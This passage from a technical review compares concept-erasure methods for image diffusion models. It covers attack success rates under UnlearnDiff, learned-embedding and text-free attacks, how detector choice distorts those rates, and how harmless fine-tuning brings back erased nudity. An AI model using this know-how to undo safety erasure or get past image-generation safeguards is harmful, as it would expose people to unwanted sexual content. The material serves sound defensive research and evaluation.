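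SAGE is the clearest counterexample. Attacks on it succeeded 1.2% of the time, about as often as attacks on DES, but it lost only 0.9 TIFA points. Most of DES's quality loss on these tests was therefore avoidable.

The lowest attack rates are too close to rank. DES and AdvUnlearn differ by 0.6 points on average, all of it from three of the 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts. Yousaf and colleagues also varied the number of neighbouring prompts that SAGE tries to preserve. The average attack rate ranged from 1.1% to 4.1% with no consistent trend, and the setting they chose had the lowest rate. STEREO's 2.5% falls within that range, so STEREO may be no weaker than SAGE.

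All of these images came from one fixed random seed. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* compares tests of 200 and 4,000 images per method on a fixed set of 200 prompts, and concludes that a reliable evaluation must vary the starting noise as well as the prompts. Users can retry a prompt with new starting noise. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing nudity, 20 attempts would have an 18% chance of producing it at least once.

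SAGE's advantage may also shrink under harder conditions. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it lost more quality, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time. Like AdvUnlearn, SAGE changes only the text encoder, and Yousaf and colleagues did not test it with a learned embedding. A method that also protected the denoising network might lose more quality.

Experiments that vary one method are more informative about trade-offs than comparisons between methods, because less else changes. Two of them point in different directions:

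- Kim and colleagues increased the weight of ReCARE's retain term from 1.0 to 1.5. The learned embedding then succeeded in 30.9% of images instead of 11.1%. CLIPScore rose slightly, from 0.305 to 0.309, so a little quality cost a lot of resistance.
- *VisualErase* trains a model to turn images that contain the concept into edited versions without it. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style without a retain term, the text-free test recovered nothing, but FID rose from 14.0 to 22.0. Adding the retain term brought FID down to 14.7, and the test still recovered nothing.

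For nudity, *VisualErase* reports almost no successful attacks of any kind, the same CLIPScore as the base model and an FID of 15.5. That is the best combination of results in its comparison, but FID and CLIPScore did not detect missing people and wrong counts in other models' images. Some of its safe images contain a blur where the clothes should be. This may matter little because the blur appears in response to unsafe prompts, unless harmless prompts sometimes trigger it too.

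### How detectors distort attack rates

An attack success rate is only as reliable as the detector used to identify successes. *VisualErase* reports an UnlearnDiff attack on its own model in which NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, a success rate of 30.5%. A stricter check classified all 36 as false alarms, which reduces the rate to zero.

The stricter check combines NudeNet with two questions to LlavaGuard, one about visible anatomy and one about the image as a whole. Underwear, bare male chests and heavily blurred bodies don't count as successes. The table shows how results for the same models change with the detector. Each cell gives the percentage under the stricter check, followed by the percentage under NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45.

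| Model | UnlearnDiff | Learned embedding | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.8 / 100.0 | 3.5 / 32.4 | 42.4 / 100.0 |
| ESD | 5.6 / 76.1 | 46.5 / 74.7 | 39.0 / 86.4 |
| MACE | 7.7 / 81.7 | 17.6 / 50.0 | 43.2 / 93.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.7 / 23.2 | 49.3 / 76.8 | 44.9 / 92.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 / 25.4 | 0.7 / 16.9 | 47.5 / 97.5 |
| *VisualErase* | 0.0 / 30.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 19.5 |

UnlearnDiff's measured success rate against MACE drops from 81.7% with NudeNet to 7.7% with the stricter check, so MACE appears to be a fairly good safeguard rather than a nearly useless one. The *VisualErase* model also appears easier to attack with UnlearnDiff than AdvUnlearn or STEREO when NudeNet is used, but all three appear about equally safe under the stricter check.

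The researchers set the stricter check's thresholds using 83 labelled images. On those images, the check raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity, and it would probably do somewhat worse on new images. The researchers also designed it while working on their own method, which benefits from it, although the check did not have access to the name of the model or the attack. The published UnlearnDiff percentages seem to come from 118 cases for the base model and *VisualErase* and from 142 for ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn, so that column doesn't compare all the models on the same cases.

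Kim and colleagues used NudeNet more cautiously, with a threshold of 0.75 and only four kinds of exposed body part, so their rates are probably less inflated. On the full I2P set, counting six kinds, they detected 209 body parts in the base model's images, while Kumar, Deria and colleagues list 646.

### When harmless fine-tuning brings content back

Suppressed content can also return without an attack. People often fine-tune a public model to teach it a new style or subject. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that concepts erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 could return after the models were fine-tuned on seemingly unrelated images.

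Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, measured the effect for nudity. They erased it from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with SDD, a related fine-tuning method, and then trained the models on one of three sets of cartoon images. Two sets came from Pokémon and Naruto, and the third, from the anime drawing site Danbooru, was meant to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They checked by hand that none of the images showed overt nudity.

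The table gives the percentage of images with exposed body parts among those generated from prompts that asked for nudity or hinted at it. In some runs, the researchers changed all the model's weights for both erasure and fine-tuning. In others, they used small add-ons to the weights for both steps. The "detached" rows show the results with their remedy.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
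|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, add-on | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD, add-on detached | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, add-on | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, add-on detached | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The base model produced slightly less nudity after the same fine-tuning, so the erased models were recovering an ability that erasure had suppressed, not learning it from the cartoons. Danbooru had the largest effect, which fits the researchers' conclusion that images closer to the erased concept restore more of it.

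Fine-tuning also affects harm categories other than nudity. On prompts for such content, a classifier judged 41.4% of an ESD model's images inappropriate before fine-tuning and 66.6% afterwards, averaged over the three datasets.

Suppressed content doesn't always return after further fine-tuning. In one experiment, Kim, Choi and colleagues erased nudity from a model by changing all its weights, then fine-tuned the model with an add-on. The share of images classified as unsafe hardly changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%.

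Nudity came back early in training, before the model had learned the cartoon style. The researchers suggest that the weights first move back towards those of the base model. As evidence, they report that subtracting the fine-tuning add-on from the base model made it produce less nudity, as if the add-on had learned the opposite of the erasure.

Collateral loss may partly explain why suppressed content returns after fine-tuning on harmless images. In the toy network, ESD lowered the prediction for "nude person" from 0.5 to −0.1, but it also lowered "person" from 0.3 to 0.0. If the network is then fine-tuned on clothed people, for whom the right prediction is 0.3, training raises the contribution of "person" by 0.3. This also raises the prediction for "nude person" to 0.2, undoing half of the suppression even though the training images contain no nudity. If a retain term had kept "person" at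 0.3, there would have been no error for fine-tuning to correct, and "nude person" would have stayed at −0.1.

If real models behave like this, methods that do less damage to images of people should also survive fine-tuning better. Even a developer who cares only about safety would then have a practical reason to reduce collateral loss. This remains a conjecture, since none of these experiments compared collateral loss with the amount of nudity that returned.

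### Keeping the safety change separate

The remedy in *Safety Alignment Backfires* is to put the erasure in an add-on and remove it during fine-tuning. The new style is trained on the base model, and the safety add-on goes back on afterwards. The final weights are

W = W₀ + S + F

where W₀ is the base model, S the safety add-on and F the fine-tuning add-on. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same sum, but it trains F while S is in place, so F can learn to cancel S. With S detached, there is nothing to cancel.

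Fine-tuning with the add-on detached worked well in the experiment. For SDD, an average of 1.8% of images showed exposed body parts afterwards, compared with 29.1% when the add-on stayed attached. Storing the erasure in an add-on did not worsen FID relative to ordinary ESD (17.95 compared with 17.97), though the base model scored 16.54. The images differed more from the base model's, with an LPIPS of 0.186 compared with 0.161 for ordinary ESD.

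The method depends on whoever does the fine-tuning to put the safety add-on back. It suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company can make sure this happens. Someone with the public weights can leave the add-on off, and the method requires giving them a base model without suppression. Kim, Choi and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution.

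Later work tries to make suppression harder to undo. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a relearning attack reversed leading unlearning methods based on fine-tuning. It proposes DiMUM as a replacement, which reportedly resists the attack better and preserves more of the model's ability to generate images. *SPQR* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether safety training survives harmless adaptation.

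Filtering the training data doesn't fully avoid the problem either. In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning the filtered model on safe images also increased its unsafe output. A developer who releases a model for others to adapt therefore needs to measure unsafe output again after typical fine-tuning, whichever suppression method they used.
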